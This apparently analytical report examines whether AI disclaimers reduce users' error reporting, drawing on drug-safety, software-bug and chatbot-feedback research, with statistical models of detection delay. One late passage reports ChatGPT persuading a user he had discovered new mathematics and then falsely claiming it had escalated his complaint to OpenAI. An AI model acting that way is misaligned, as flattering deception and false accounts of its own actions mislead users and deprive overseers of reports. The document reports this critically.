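Regulators' records show the combined effect of a warning on n and r. When the FDA issues an alert about a side effect, clinicians and patients learn to look for it, but they also learn that the FDA already knows about it. If the second effect is stronger, reports of that side effect should fall.

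Reports of a side effect have sometimes risen sharply after a warning. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes French records in which reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a warning in 2001. It suggests that such increases may occur because health professionals have learned about the side effect, without any real increase in cases. If so, n would have risen enough to outweigh any fall in r.

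Hoffman and colleagues tested whether alerts usually have this effect by comparing the number of reports before and after alerts for 100 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 43 of the drugs, they also made the same comparison around a sham alert, an arbitrary date five quarters before the real one. Over four quarters, total reports rose by a median of 5% after real alerts and 30% after sham ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* likewise found no overall change after alerts or label changes for 31 drugs. Reports rose for 11 and fell or stayed the same for 20.

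One of Hoffman and colleagues' results looks like evidence that alerts suppress reports. Reports of the side effect named in the alert fell by a median of 4.8% over the four quarters after real alerts but rose by 59.3% after sham ones (p = .0001).

The timing suggests that reports may have levelled off for reasons other than the alert. The sham date was five quarters before the real one, so the year after the sham alert was also the year before the real alert. Reports of the named side effects had therefore been climbing steeply until the real alert, then levelled off. A surge in reports is one reason regulators issue alerts, and reports that have just surged often level off by themselves. The study also included only side effects with at least five reports in both the quarter of the alert and the quarter before, which favours side effects whose reports were near a peak.

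Doctors may also have prescribed the drug less often, or kept it from high-risk patients, which would lower N or e. The comparison cannot separate these changes from a fall in r. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that alerts have little effect on most reporting. Hoffman and three of the four co-authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., which sold analyses of these data and so had an interest in showing that the data were reliable.

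Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015), in *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, looked for suppression more directly. They took 5,967 side effects reported to one manufacturer in the first two years after each of five drugs launched, and separated those featured prominently in the package insert, for instance under its warnings, from the rest. If clinicians lose interest in reporting side effects they know well, the ratio of prominent to other reported side effects should fall over time.

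The ratio fell steadily for one drug and showed no clear pattern for the other four. This is some evidence against a strong suppressing effect, based on behaviour rather than stated reasons. But company representatives in Japan collect most of the reports, and Matsuda and colleagues suggest that the representatives may ask clinicians specifically about prominent side effects. Such questions could offset any reluctance to volunteer a report. Changes in the patients could also have affected the ratio, and the researchers all worked for the manufacturer.

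### Leaflets that ask for reports

Since a reform of EU drug-safety law took effect in 2012, drug leaflets have had to include a standard text asking patients to report suspected side effects. Patients therefore read the warning about side effects and the request to report them in the same document, much as early ChatGPT users saw both a warning and a request for reports when they signed up.

Patient reports rose by about 24% from 2011 to 2013, according to *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, which also puts patients' share of reported reactions at around 30% each year from 2014. *A patient-centred web-based adverse drug reaction reporting system* puts their share of reports in 2019 at only 16.5%. One report can list several reactions, which may explain some of the difference.

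But the reform also changed who could report and which reports reached the EU database. According to *Adverse drug reactions reported by consumers for nervous system medications in Europe*, only five European countries officially accepted reports from consumers by 2012. Before July of that year, countries had to forward only the serious ones. The number of patient reports could therefore have risen even if nobody had read the new text in the leaflets.

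*Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting by Patients in 12 European Countries* (Valinciute-Jankauskiene and Kubiliene, 2021) covers countries that introduced patient reporting in 2012 and 2013. Reports rose significantly in all 12. All the countries publicised the new system on their regulators' websites, and some also used social media, leaflets or posters. This suggests that people will report more when a regulator accepts their reports and publicises the system, but it does not isolate the effect of a sentence in a leaflet.

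Few patients report side effects, even though leaflets invite them to. About 122,000 people in the EU did so in 2019, or roughly one for every 2,000 people using prescription medicines. This shows that a printed request does not by itself make reporting common, but it is not an estimate of r, because many of the others had no side effect to report.

An easier way to report side effects may help more. In the UK, total reports from patients and health professionals rose from 30,025 to 55,159 in the year after the regulator launched a reporting app, according to the 2026 paper by Dedefo and colleagues. This is another before-and-after comparison, and publicity for the app may have contributed. Some of the Australians interviewed for the paper heard nothing back after reporting a side effect, and one no longer saw the point of having reported it.

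### How far the comparison applies to AI

A drug leaflet lists specific side effects, whereas "AI can make mistakes" doesn't specify any errors. Users could take the disclaimer to mean that every error is expected, or they could feel that none is, because "mistakes" describes a wrong train time less specifically than "dizziness" describes feeling dizzy.

The South African survey gives a hint about which is more likely. Among lay people who had not reported a side effect, 57% agreed that there was no need to because all medicines have side effects, and 72% agreed that there was no need to because they had read about their particular one. A vague expectation can therefore be a reason for not reporting almost as often as a specific one. But people may have formed this belief over years of taking medicines, and a single line of text might not create it.

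The lack of detail probably matters more for n. A man who reads that a drug can cause erectile dysfunction knows what to look for, but reading that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a chatbot user know which errors to look for. Leaflets also help patients work out whether a symptom was caused by the drug or by something else, such as age, illness or a bad night's sleep. A traveller who discovers that a chatbot gave the wrong train time doesn't need this help, because the source of the error is already clear. A general AI disclaimer therefore can't raise n in either of these ways, yet users can still treat it as a reason not to report. If users read both, the balance between n and r is likely to be worse for the disclaimer than for the leaflet.

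"Known" also means something different for a side effect than for an AI error. A regulator that has approved a leaflet listing dizziness already has evidence that the drug can cause it, so one more mild case adds little, and reporting rules often treat listed effects as less urgent. An AI company may not know about the old timetable, so a user who, like the Australian patient, doesn't report a problem because it seems to be known already could be withholding new information.

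Some of the other reasons in the surveys apply to AI with or without a disclaimer. The most common reason for not reporting in South Africa was that the side effect would go away once the person stopped taking the medicine. The traveller can likewise solve the problem by checking the railway's website. Of the people who had reported a side effect, 92% said they wanted to help keep others safe and 88% said they were worried about what was happening to them. A wrong train time gives people much less reason for either, so r is probably lower for most chatbot errors than for side effects, even without a footer.

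AI companies could still copy the more promising features of leaflets by naming a likely error and asking users to report it. A disclaimer such as "Train times may be out of date. Tell us if you find a wrong one" would tell users what to check and that the company wants their reports. The evidence for naming the error comes from trials in which researchers asked people about their side effects, and the support for requesting reports comes mainly from what patients in Ghana said would have brought them back to the clinic. It is still a guess that doing both would lead chatbot users to volunteer more reports.

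## How often users report software and AI errors, and what stops them

A software bug is more like a chatbot's error than a side effect is, because users can usually tell which product is at fault. Software makers have also long used "beta" labels to admit faults in advance, often with a request to report problems. Their experience and studies of how people give feedback to chatbots help test the idea that a disclaimer is a small obstacle to reporting compared with several others.

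### Who reports software bugs

Mozilla keeps a public database where anyone can report a bug in its software. Ko and Chilana (2010), in *user feedback in software evolution*, analysed 496,766 of these reports, which spanned 15 years and involved 152,877 e-mail addresses. Only about 2% of the addresses belonged to developers, while 80% belonged to people outside the development team who had filed reports, and the rest to people who had only commented. Most of the addresses (64%) appear on only one report.

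The outsiders filed 54% of all reports, but developers fixed the problem in only 13% of these. They closed another 42% as duplicates and 38% as incomplete, invalid or impossible to reproduce. About 8,000 people, or 6% of the outsiders, filed half of the outsiders' reports that led to a fix. Ko and Chilana conclude that reporting bugs is a skill that few users acquire, perhaps because their first attempts go badly. "Do you do your own x-rays before going to the doctor?" one nursing student asked the developers after spending a lot of time isolating an error.

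The database doesn't record people who found a bug and didn't report it, so it can't be used to estimate the reporting rate, r. It does show that some people's reports are far more useful than others'. Mozilla might lose few fixes if a notice discouraged thousands of casual reporters, but could lose many if it discouraged the 8,000 who had learned to write good reports over several years. A line of text seems unlikely to discourage people with that much experience.

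*Understanding Expressions of Unwanted Behaviors in Open Bug Reporting* (Chilana, Ko and Wobbrock, 2010) sorted 1,000 Mozilla bug reports into seven kinds of violated expectation. It found that users largely described bugs as violations of their own expectations. A disclaimer might lower those expectations and so reduce reports.

Other reporters compared Firefox with an earlier version or a rival browser. One complained that the latest version imported only one certificate from each file, when it used to import them all. A user who remembers that a chatbot got the train times right last month would still remember that after reading "AI can make mistakes." Disclaimers will therefore probably discourage reports of isolated wrong answers more than reports that a product has got worse.

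### What a beta label adds

The number of outsiders active in Mozilla's bug database rose sharply before new releases of Firefox, when people were trying unfinished versions. These people had good reason to expect errors and still reported them, so expecting errors doesn't always prevent reports. But the peaks don't show that labelling a version as unfinished increases reports, because unfinished versions also contain more bugs, attract people who like testing software, and come with requests for reports.

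In *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Beta Testers and Regular Users*, Stavova and colleagues examined who chooses to be a tester by comparing people who installed a beta version of ESET's security software in 2015 with people who installed the regular version in early 2016. After removing duplicates, they had records of 576,170 installations. Anyone could become a beta tester, and testers got the product free.

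| | Beta testers | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 33.0 | 35.7 |
| Self-rated computer skill, out of 6 | 4.46 | 4.18 |
| Opened the screen for changing the installation folder | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Answered a voluntary questionnaire | 7.8% | 5.6% |

Testers were also more often men and IT technicians. The two groups differed most in where they lived, with testers more common in Europe and South America and regular users more common in Asia and Africa. Their computers were similar. A beta test could therefore reveal most hardware conflicts but miss a bad translation in a country with few testers.

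The questionnaire gives a rough idea of how much self-selection matters. At the end of installation, ESET told both groups that their answers would help improve its products. Testers were 1.4 times as likely to answer, before they had used the new version long enough to find many bugs. Suppose this difference carried over to bug reports, and testers reported 3% of the bugs they noticed while regular users reported 1%. Self-selection would then account for a factor of 1.4 in that threefold difference, and the beta label, the request for reports and any easier way of sending them would account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 (3 ÷ 1.4).

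Even the 1.4 reflects more than self-selection. Testers knew they were installing a beta version, which may have made them feel obliged to help. They had also completed an earlier questionnaire to get access, so people who dislike questionnaires had already dropped out. To isolate the label's effect, ESET would have had to give the same version to similar people with and without the word "beta", and ask both groups for reports in the same way.

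Beta testing is a better comparison for Google's Labs, which people choose to use, than for AI Overviews. Someone who reads the footer under an AI Overview has been warned of faults, as a beta tester has, but hasn't volunteered to look for them.

### Known issues and other people's reports

Mozilla encourages users to search its database for an existing report before filing a new one. The database is in effect a public list of known issues, far more specific than an AI disclaimer. Still, 70% of the outsiders' duplicates concerned problems that Mozilla had known about for more than a month. We would expect few such reports if knowing that a company is aware of a fault stopped people from reporting it. Ko and Chilana read 100 duplicates and found that developers had closed 88 on the same day, and that most had a single comment reminding the reporter to search first.

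But many of these reporters may not have searched at all, and the figures leave out people who searched, found their bug on the list and closed the page. The records therefore can't establish whether the list reduced duplicates. It would have halved them if one person gave up for every person who filed a duplicate, but had no effect if nobody gave up.

Losing duplicate reports can also do harm. Ko and Chilana found that repeated reports of the same problem sometimes led to a fix, presumably because they showed developers how many people it affected. A company that discourages reports of known errors may lose this information.

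A user may also stay silent because someone else has probably reported the error, just as some of the Australians with side effects left reporting to a health professional. A model from game theory, the volunteer's dilemma, shows how this belief could lower r. Suppose k people notice the same bug. Each gains b if the company hears about it from anyone, and reporting costs c in time and effort, where c is less than b. Someone who reports ends up with b − c. Someone who waits gets b unless all the others also stay silent. If everyone reports with the same probability p, reporting and waiting are equally attractive when:

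(1 − p)^(k − 1) = c / b

In a model where the effort of reporting a bug equals half the benefit each person would get from a fix, each of two people reports it with a probability of 50%. With 100 people, that probability falls to 0.7%. The chance that nobody reports rises from 25% to about 50%, so the company may be less likely to hear about a bug that more people have noticed. The model assumes that people care about the fix and reason carefully about what the others will do, so it doesn't describe someone who clicks thumbs-down out of annoyance.

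A disclaimer could make errors seem so common that users assume somebody has already reported the one they found. That assumption is often less justified for a chatbot than for a browser. Thousands of people can run into the same Firefox bug, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so the traveller with the old timetable could be the only person who saw that mistake.

### Complaints inside a chat

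Users can tell a chatbot directly that its answer is wrong, but *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.89% of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback in the user's own words. The conversations come from WildChat, a collection of chats from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3.89% figure to Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), but that paper, *WildFeedback*, reports a different one. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and found feedback in 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange. The percentages differ partly because most WildChat conversations contain only one question and one answer, so there is no later message in which the user could comment. But the counts differ too, since 3.89%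 represents about 39,000 conversations, roughly twice as many as Shi and colleagues list.

Other researchers used broader definitions and reached much higher figures. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection. They counted rephrased questions and requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback, and found it in more than half of users' later messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), 83% of the messages that WildChat users sent after the fifth turn were new attempts that added some detail or comment. However, someone who asks for a label on a graph may not have found an error.

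Users pointed out a factual error in perhaps 1.4% of the messages in Shi and colleagues' data. GPT-4 marked 27,711 of the 628,467 messages as dissatisfied. People who checked a sample of 50 conversations found that GPT-4 had caught only 48.4% of the dissatisfied messages, and that 83.3% of the messages it marked did express dissatisfaction. Adjusting for both gives about 47,700 dissatisfied messages (27,711 × 0.833 ÷ 0.484), or 7.6% of the total. In the sample, half of the dissatisfaction concerned revisions and 18.6% concerned factual errors, and 18.6% of 7.6% is about 1.4%. This figure can't be used to estimate r, because nobody knows how many errors the users noticed.

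These complaints also differ from clicks on a feedback button. A user who writes "that's last year's timetable" may get a better answer within seconds, while a thumbs-down goes to the company and may help only future users. Such clicks can be very rare. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of one coding assistant rated 0.6% of turns. A complaint inside a chat is an implicit signal, not an error report, because the user is addressing the chatbot and the company learns of the complaint only if it searches its logs.

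A disclaimer that AI makes mistakes could make reporting a wrong answer to the company seem pointless, but users would still have reason to ask for another attempt in the chat, since that takes only one sentence. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* suggests that people would give more written feedback if they knew that models would learn from it. If so, a notice explaining this could make complaints inside a chat more useful without sending users to a separate form, but the suggestion is untested.

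### What ChatGPT users said in 2023

The most detailed survey of why people do or don't use ChatGPT's feedback buttons dates from May 2023, when the product was six months old. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 users, whom they recruited through their own social media accounts, forums popular with AI developers, and Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They screened Prolific participants by asking whether they used chatbots and had given feedback.

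The sample therefore consisted mostly of people who give feedback. Of the 526 people, 84% had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback features, and 76% had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. More than three-quarters were under 35, and about a fifth worked or had worked in AI or data science. Cooper and Zafiroglu caution that their results don't represent ChatGPT users in general. The interface had also changed by May 2024, when people who clicked thumbs-down saw a list of categories instead of an empty text box.

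The survey is more useful for its list of obstacles. The table shows why 78 people had not submitted feedback.

| Reason | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the option | 27 | 34.6% |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 | 26.9% |
| Satisfied, so saw no need | 17 | 21.8% |
| Unsure how to give feedback | 7 | 9.0% |
| Other | 5 | 6.4% |
| Dissatisfied, but doubted feedback would help | 1 | 1.3% |

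In total, 34 people (44%) either didn't know about the option or didn't know how to use it (first and fourth rows). But 95% of the people who had used the features found them easy. In this sample, finding out about the features seems to have been a bigger problem than using them.

The table can't show that disclaimers are harmless, because Cooper and Zafiroglu didn't list them as a reason for not reporting errors. Each person also appears in only one row. Someone who had never seen the button and also thought errors were too normal to report would count only as unaware, and might still not report errors after learning about the button.

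Cooper and Zafiroglu asked the 152 people who had written comments why they wrote them. Each motive a person chose got one point, and the main motive got two more if the person chose several. "To contribute to AI development" scored 159, compared with 74 for reporting a technical issue or bug and 32 for expressing social or ethical concerns. A disclaimer gives someone who wants to improve AI no obvious reason to stop giving feedback, and may remind them that the product needs improving. But this motive is probably less common among people who have never studied AI or joined a forum about it.

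Only 17 of the 152 had received a follow-up from OpenAI, and 15 of those were satisfied with it. Almost half neither agreed nor disagreed that their reasons for writing had been addressed, perhaps because they had no way to know. Lack of a reply can't explain why someone has never given feedback, but it could stop people from reporting a second time, as it did for one of the Australian patients. A one-time survey can't show how many people this affects.

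### Four barriers to useful feedback

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues ran two studies of why people give chatbots so little useful feedback, meaning comments made to the chatbot itself. The results therefore apply only indirectly to reports sent to a company. In the first study, they interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities, and five were less experienced, including schoolteachers and retired people.

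The researchers analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers try to be relevant, truthful, clear and as informative as necessary. They noted where either the chatbot or the user fell short, and identified four barriers.

The first is a loss of common ground, in which a chatbot drifts from the task and the user abandons the conversation instead of correcting the chatbot. Ten of the 16 participants described chatbots losing track. One said, "You may have to spend hours telling it the right context". Someone who starts a new chat has noticed that something went wrong but doesn't explain what.

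Another barrier is that answers are hard to verify, which mainly lowers the noticing rate, n. One participant said that out of five papers a chatbot cited, "it makes up one or two". Another looked at an answer's overall structure but didn't check every line, and called this "more of a gut check". Neither knowing that some citations are invented nor skimming an answer's structure would reveal a plausible but wrong train time.

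The communication barrier arises when users know something is wrong but can't describe it, and the chatbot doesn't ask. One participant knew what they wanted but said, "I can't phrase it so the model understands". The remaining barrier is informativeness. Chatbots may leave out details or make changes nobody requested, and users often respond with too little information to help. One participant said, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it."

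These two barriers probably matter less for a thumbs-down, which needs no explanation, but the developer learns little about the error from it. A user who reaches Google's form for AI Overviews and can't explain the error may give up or send something vague.

In their second study, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues built an interface called FeedbackGPT to lower the barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo changes, compare two versions side by side, or ask the chatbot to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. They could also get advice on a comment before sending it, reuse common instructions with one click, and open a panel where the chatbot asked questions to clarify a vague complaint.

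Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, such as a fellowship application and a proposal for improving a neighbourhood. They used ChatGPT for one and FeedbackGPT for the other, in random order, for at least 20 minutes each. The researchers then judged every comment participants made to the chatbot.

| Measure | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
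| Comments that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded comments | 78% | 85% |
| Average length of a comment, in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences except the one in clarity were statistically significant. The chatbot failed about as often in both conditions, so the improvement probably did not come from participants having different problems to comment on. Participants also said FeedbackGPT made it easier to give feedback, but nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them. They rated their productivity and the finished text almost the same with either system.

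The experiment shows that an interface can change what people write, but some of the improvement follows almost automatically from the design, because a comment attached to a highlighted sentence already specifies what needs changing. The measured comment length may also include the highlighted text, since FeedbackGPT added it to the user's message. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues describe the feedback as more frequent, but their main measure of quantity was the length of each comment, not the number of errors people commented on. The participants were also in a study and had a text to finish, so the results give no estimate of r in ordinary use.

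### Reports that reach the wrong place or nobody

People who want to report an error can still fail to reach anyone who could fix it. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing reporting channels, particularly those run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Ordinary users are unlikely to find these channels if many specialists don't know about them.

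The forms also vary widely in length. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while one from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has 53. Longpre and colleagues explain that a company may need to know which version of a model someone used, in which product and with which settings, before it can reproduce a flaw, but that each extra question makes people less likely to finish the form. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

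Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw. Someone who reports a flaw to one company may reasonably assume that the others will find out, but they probably won't unless that person contacts each one. The researchers think this extra work discourages reporting.

Longpre and colleagues' solution, FLARE-AI, is a single form with six required fields. It starts with three yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to skip irrelevant ones later. The reporter can then send the same report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. In early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as adding an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring its effect on reporting rates to future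 research.

An ordinary user may instead try to report a problem through the chatbot, as Allan Brooks did. Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a Canadian with no advanced training in mathematics, that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. When he realised this was false, he told ChatGPT he wanted to report what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review, and later again said it had done so. But it had no way to file a report, as OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analysed the conversation. Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support team directly, and received automated messages before he reached a person.

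Brooks had noticed the error, cared a great deal about it and tried to report it. If he had believed ChatGPT's false confirmation and stopped there, he would have thought OpenAI had a report that it never received. A general disclaimer would hardly have helped, because few people would read "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as a warning that a promised report does not exist. Linking users to the real reporting form, or having the chatbot submit a report and show a receipt, would solve the problem more directly. One case can't show how often this happens, and any count of reports received would miss such failures.

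### Where a disclaimer could add to the problem

Interface design is the only obstacle to AI feedback in these studies whose effect was measured by experiment, and that experiment measured the quality of comments more than their number. The evidence that people don't know where to report comes from what they told researchers. Longpre and colleagues' view that long or duplicate forms discourage reports is plausible but untested. These obstacles probably reduce r more than disclaimers do, but this has not been proven.

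Even if they do, a disclaimer can still matter. For a report to reach the company, a user who has noticed an error must know how to report it, decide to do so, and complete the report. Write a for the share of noticed errors where the user knows of a channel, w for the share of those that the user decides to report, and f for the share of those reports that the user completes and sends to the right place. Then:

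r = a × w × f

Suppose a is 50%, w is 2.5% and f is 80%, so that r is 1%. The developer in the earlier example, whose users notice 6,000 errors a day, would then receive 60 reports a day. If every user knew about the feedback button, and those who had just learned of it were as willing to use it as the rest, reports would double to 120. If removing a disclaimer raised w from 2.5% to 3%, reports would rise only to 72. These values are illustrative, but they show that even if a disclaimer reduces reports, telling users about the button could increase them more than removing the disclaimer would.

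Because the three shares are multiplied together, the disclaimer prevents more reports once the larger obstacle is gone. Removing the disclaimer brings in 12 more reports a day when *a* is 50%, and 24 more when *a* is 100%. A company that has fixed its reporting channels therefore has more reason to test its disclaimer.

A disclaimer is most likely to affect whether users think an error is worth reporting, by making it seem expected or already known. It could also strengthen a user's belief that a report won't change anything, although only one of the 78 people in the 2023 survey gave that reason. It has little obvious effect on the effort of reporting, because it doesn't make a form longer or an error harder to describe. A footer that tells people to check answers doesn't make checking easier, but it shouldn't make it harder either.

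The wording of a footer could also affect whether users know that they can report errors. Inexperienced users in the interviews did not know that they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT had never asked for it. Adding "Tell us if you find one" to a footer that warns of errors would inform these users, even if the warning itself made some of them less inclined to report.

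## How fewer reports slow the detection of failures

If a disclaimer lowers the reporting rate, r, the developer may still hear about a failure, but later. The delay depends on how many answers the failure affects and on whether the disclaimer discourages all kinds of reports or mainly one.

### A sudden rise in errors

In the earlier example, a product gives a million answers a day, 2% of them wrong, and the developer receives 60 reports. Suppose a bad update raises the error rate to 3%. If users notice and report the same shares of errors as before, reports rise to 90.

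The daily count of reports would vary even if nothing changed, so the developer has to judge whether 90 is unusual. If people report independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and its standard deviation is the square root of its average. For an average of 60, the standard deviation is about 7.7, so 90 is about 3.9 standard deviations above average. A developer who investigates any count more than three standard deviations above average would investigate on the first day.

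If a disclaimer has already halved r, the same update raises reports from 30 to 45 on average. The standard deviation is now about 5.5, so the rise is only about 2.7 standard deviations, which is too small to set off the alarm. But actual counts vary by chance. On the first day after the update, the alarm would go off with a probability of about 75% at the full reporting rate and about 40% at half of it.

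The developer can make up for the lost reports by waiting. Let λ be the normal number of reports a day and g the proportional rise in errors, which is 0.5 for the bad update. Over t days the developer would normally expect λ × t reports, and the update adds another g × λ × t. Dividing the extra reports by the standard deviation, √(λ × t), gives the size of the rise in standard deviations:

z = g × √(λ × t)

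Setting z to 3 and solving for t gives the wait for an alarm:

t = 9 / (g² × λ)

Since λ = N × e × n × r, the wait is proportional to 1/r, so halving r doubles it. For the bad update, the wait would be 1.2 days instead of 0.6, which hardly matters. But if an update raised the error rate only from 2% to 2.2%, the wait would grow from 15 days to 30. In those extra 15 days, the update would cause another 30,000 wrong answers.

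Real counts vary more than this, because people use products differently at weekends and one popular post can prompt many complaints at once. If these swings add a standard deviation equal to 20% of the average, the rise from 60 to 90 is only 2.1 standard deviations, and the rise from 30 to 45 is 1.8. A rise in reports is then weaker evidence of a failure, but halving r also makes less difference, because the swings shrink along with the count.

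### Faults that affect few answers

Now suppose an update makes the chatbot give a dangerous drug dose in 20 answers a day. If users notice 30% of these errors and report 1% of the ones they notice, the developer receives 0.06 extra reports a day on top of the usual 60. An alarm based on the total number of reports could not detect that increase, so someone has to read a report about the fault and recognise how serious it is.

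The average wait for a first report is 1 / (20 × 0.3 × 0.01), or about 17 days. Halving r increases the wait to about 33 days, and the number of dangerous answers the chatbot gives before the first report from about 330 to about 670. The wait could also be longer than average. The probability of receiving no report in the first 30 days is 17% at the full reporting rate and 41% at half that rate.

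A single report may not persuade anyone that the fault is real, especially if the chatbot gives the right dose when an engineer tries the same question. If the developer acts only after five reports, the drop in reporting lengthens the average wait from 83 days to 167.

Users may well report a dangerous dose more readily than a wrong train time. If r were 10% for the dose error, the first report would take 1.7 days on average, and halving r would add less than two days. The delay is therefore longest for errors that users seldom notice or report even without a disclaimer. A disclaimer that also got more people to check answers would cause less delay. If it raised n from 30% to 45% while halving r from 1% to 0.5%, the first report would take about 22 days, compared with 17 days without the disclaimer and 33 days if n stayed at 30%.

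### When a drop in reports looks like an improvement

A fall in reports can mean that the model has improved or that users are reporting less, and the count alone can't show which. A developer that has just released a new model may therefore take the fall as a sign of success, even if the new model is worse. Suppose the new model raises the error rate from 2% to 3%, and on the same day the developer introduces a disclaimer that halves r, the share of errors that users report. Reports fall from 60 to 45. The developer sees what looks like a 25% improvement, although users are getting 50% more wrong answers. After a few weeks, the developer treats 45 as the normal count and judges later updates against it.

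Reviewers who checked 2,000 random answers before the release and 2,000 after it would find about 40 errors before and about 60 after, however many errors users reported. A fall in r matters much less to a company that does this regularly, at least for errors common enough to appear in the sample.

### Losing all reports or only one kind

Drug regulators have a similar difficulty, because their databases don't show how many people take each medicine. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on veterinary research, gives an example from human medicine. In 2024 there were 727 reports of side effects for paracetamol and 10 for meloxicam, an anti-inflammatory drug. The commentary suggests that the difference might simply be because people take paracetamol more often.

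A common solution is to compare what the reports are about instead of how many there are. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, introduced a way of doing this, drawing on the UK's database of spontaneous reports. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

For the drug under study, a is the number of reports of a particular side effect and b is the number of reports of all others. For the comparison drugs, c and d are the same counts. Researchers still use the ratio. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists*, a 2026 study of allergy and asthma drugs, treats a side effect as a potential signal only if it has a PRR above 2, has at least three reports, and meets some further statistical conditions.

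An AI developer could use the PRR to compare versions of a product. Suppose 40 of the 400 reports on a new version concern privacy problems, such as the chatbot revealing someone's address, compared with 100 of the 4,000 reports on other versions. Privacy problems make up 10% of reports on the new version and 2.5% on the others, so the PRR is 4. The table shows what happens if a notice shown only on the new version reduces reports in different ways.

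| Reports lost on the new version | Privacy reports | All reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 400 | 4.0 |
| Half of every kind | 20 | 200 | 4.0 |
| Half of the privacy reports only | 20 | 380 | 2.1 |
| Half of everything except privacy reports | 40 | 220 | 7.3 |

If reports of every type fall by the same proportion, the ratio stays at 4, although the developer can be less sure of it with fewer reports. If only privacy reports fall by that proportion, the ratio drops to about 2.1, just above the usual threshold of 2. A slightly larger loss of privacy reports, about 53%, would take it below the threshold.

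The last row shows the most likely result of a footer about mistakes. Users may take "AI can make mistakes" to cover a wrong train time, but they are unlikely to think it covers a leaked address. Privacy problems would then stand out more, while factual errors would make up a smaller share of reports and be easier to overlook.

The statistical theory behind this comes from van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*. They studied the reporting odds ratio, a close relative of the PRR that divides a/b by c/d. In terms of the example, let r₁ be the reporting rate for privacy errors on the new version and r₂ the rate for other errors on that version. Let r₃ and r₄ be the same two rates on the other versions. Their result is then equivalent to:

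observed odds ratio = true odds ratio × (r₁ × r₄) / (r₂ × r₃)

If people report less about everything, all four rates fall by the same factor, which cancels out of the ratio. The drop also cancels if people report less about one version (lowering r₁ and r₂) or about one kind of error on every version (lowering r₁ and r₃). The ratio is wrong only if reporting of one kind of error changes on one version and not on the others.

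In medicine, for example, van der Heijden and colleagues write that people rarely report hair loss from chemotherapy, although it is a common effect, because patients and doctors accept it as part of a necessary treatment. Hair loss is a much rarer effect of terbinafine, an antifungal drug that people often take to improve the look of their nails, but the Dutch reporting centre receives reports of it relatively often. Comparing the two treatments by reports would therefore make hair loss from chemotherapy seem less common than it is.

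A disclaimer footer that appears on every version of a system does little to distort a developer's comparisons between versions, even if it discourages reports of factual errors in particular. Adding the footer with a new version is a bigger problem, because if reports of factual errors then fall, the developer can't tell whether the errors have become rarer or users have stopped reporting them.

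The PRR can't detect a uniform rise in errors. If an update makes every kind of error 50% more common, each kind keeps its share of the reports and the ratio stays the same, so the developer still needs the total count to detect the change. Using the PRR also requires sorting the reports by subject, which is impossible for a thumbs-down without a comment.

### Evidence from users who don't report

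AI developers would need fewer error reports if they could detect failures from users' ordinary messages. *Reading Between the Lines* tested this on a coding assistant at Google. The researchers used nine weeks of logs from spring 2025, covering 372 randomly chosen users and about 6,300 conversations with about 36,000 turns. Users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of those turns, or 0.6%.

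The method relies on people reacting to an answer in their next message. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rated the sentiment of each of these messages on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. It often mistook pasted error logs for anger, so the researchers added a step to separate out the logs and rate only the developer's own words. The model found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%, which together is more than 13 times the share of turns with a click.

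Two of the researchers checked 50 turns from each category by hand. Their labels matched the model's for 85% of negative turns, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. The neutral figure suggests that the model misses many turns that express sentiment. If a quarter of all the turns it called neutral expressed some, it missed about 6,750 turns and flagged about 2,900. The researchers recommend the method for finding conversations worth reading, which doesn't require catching every one.

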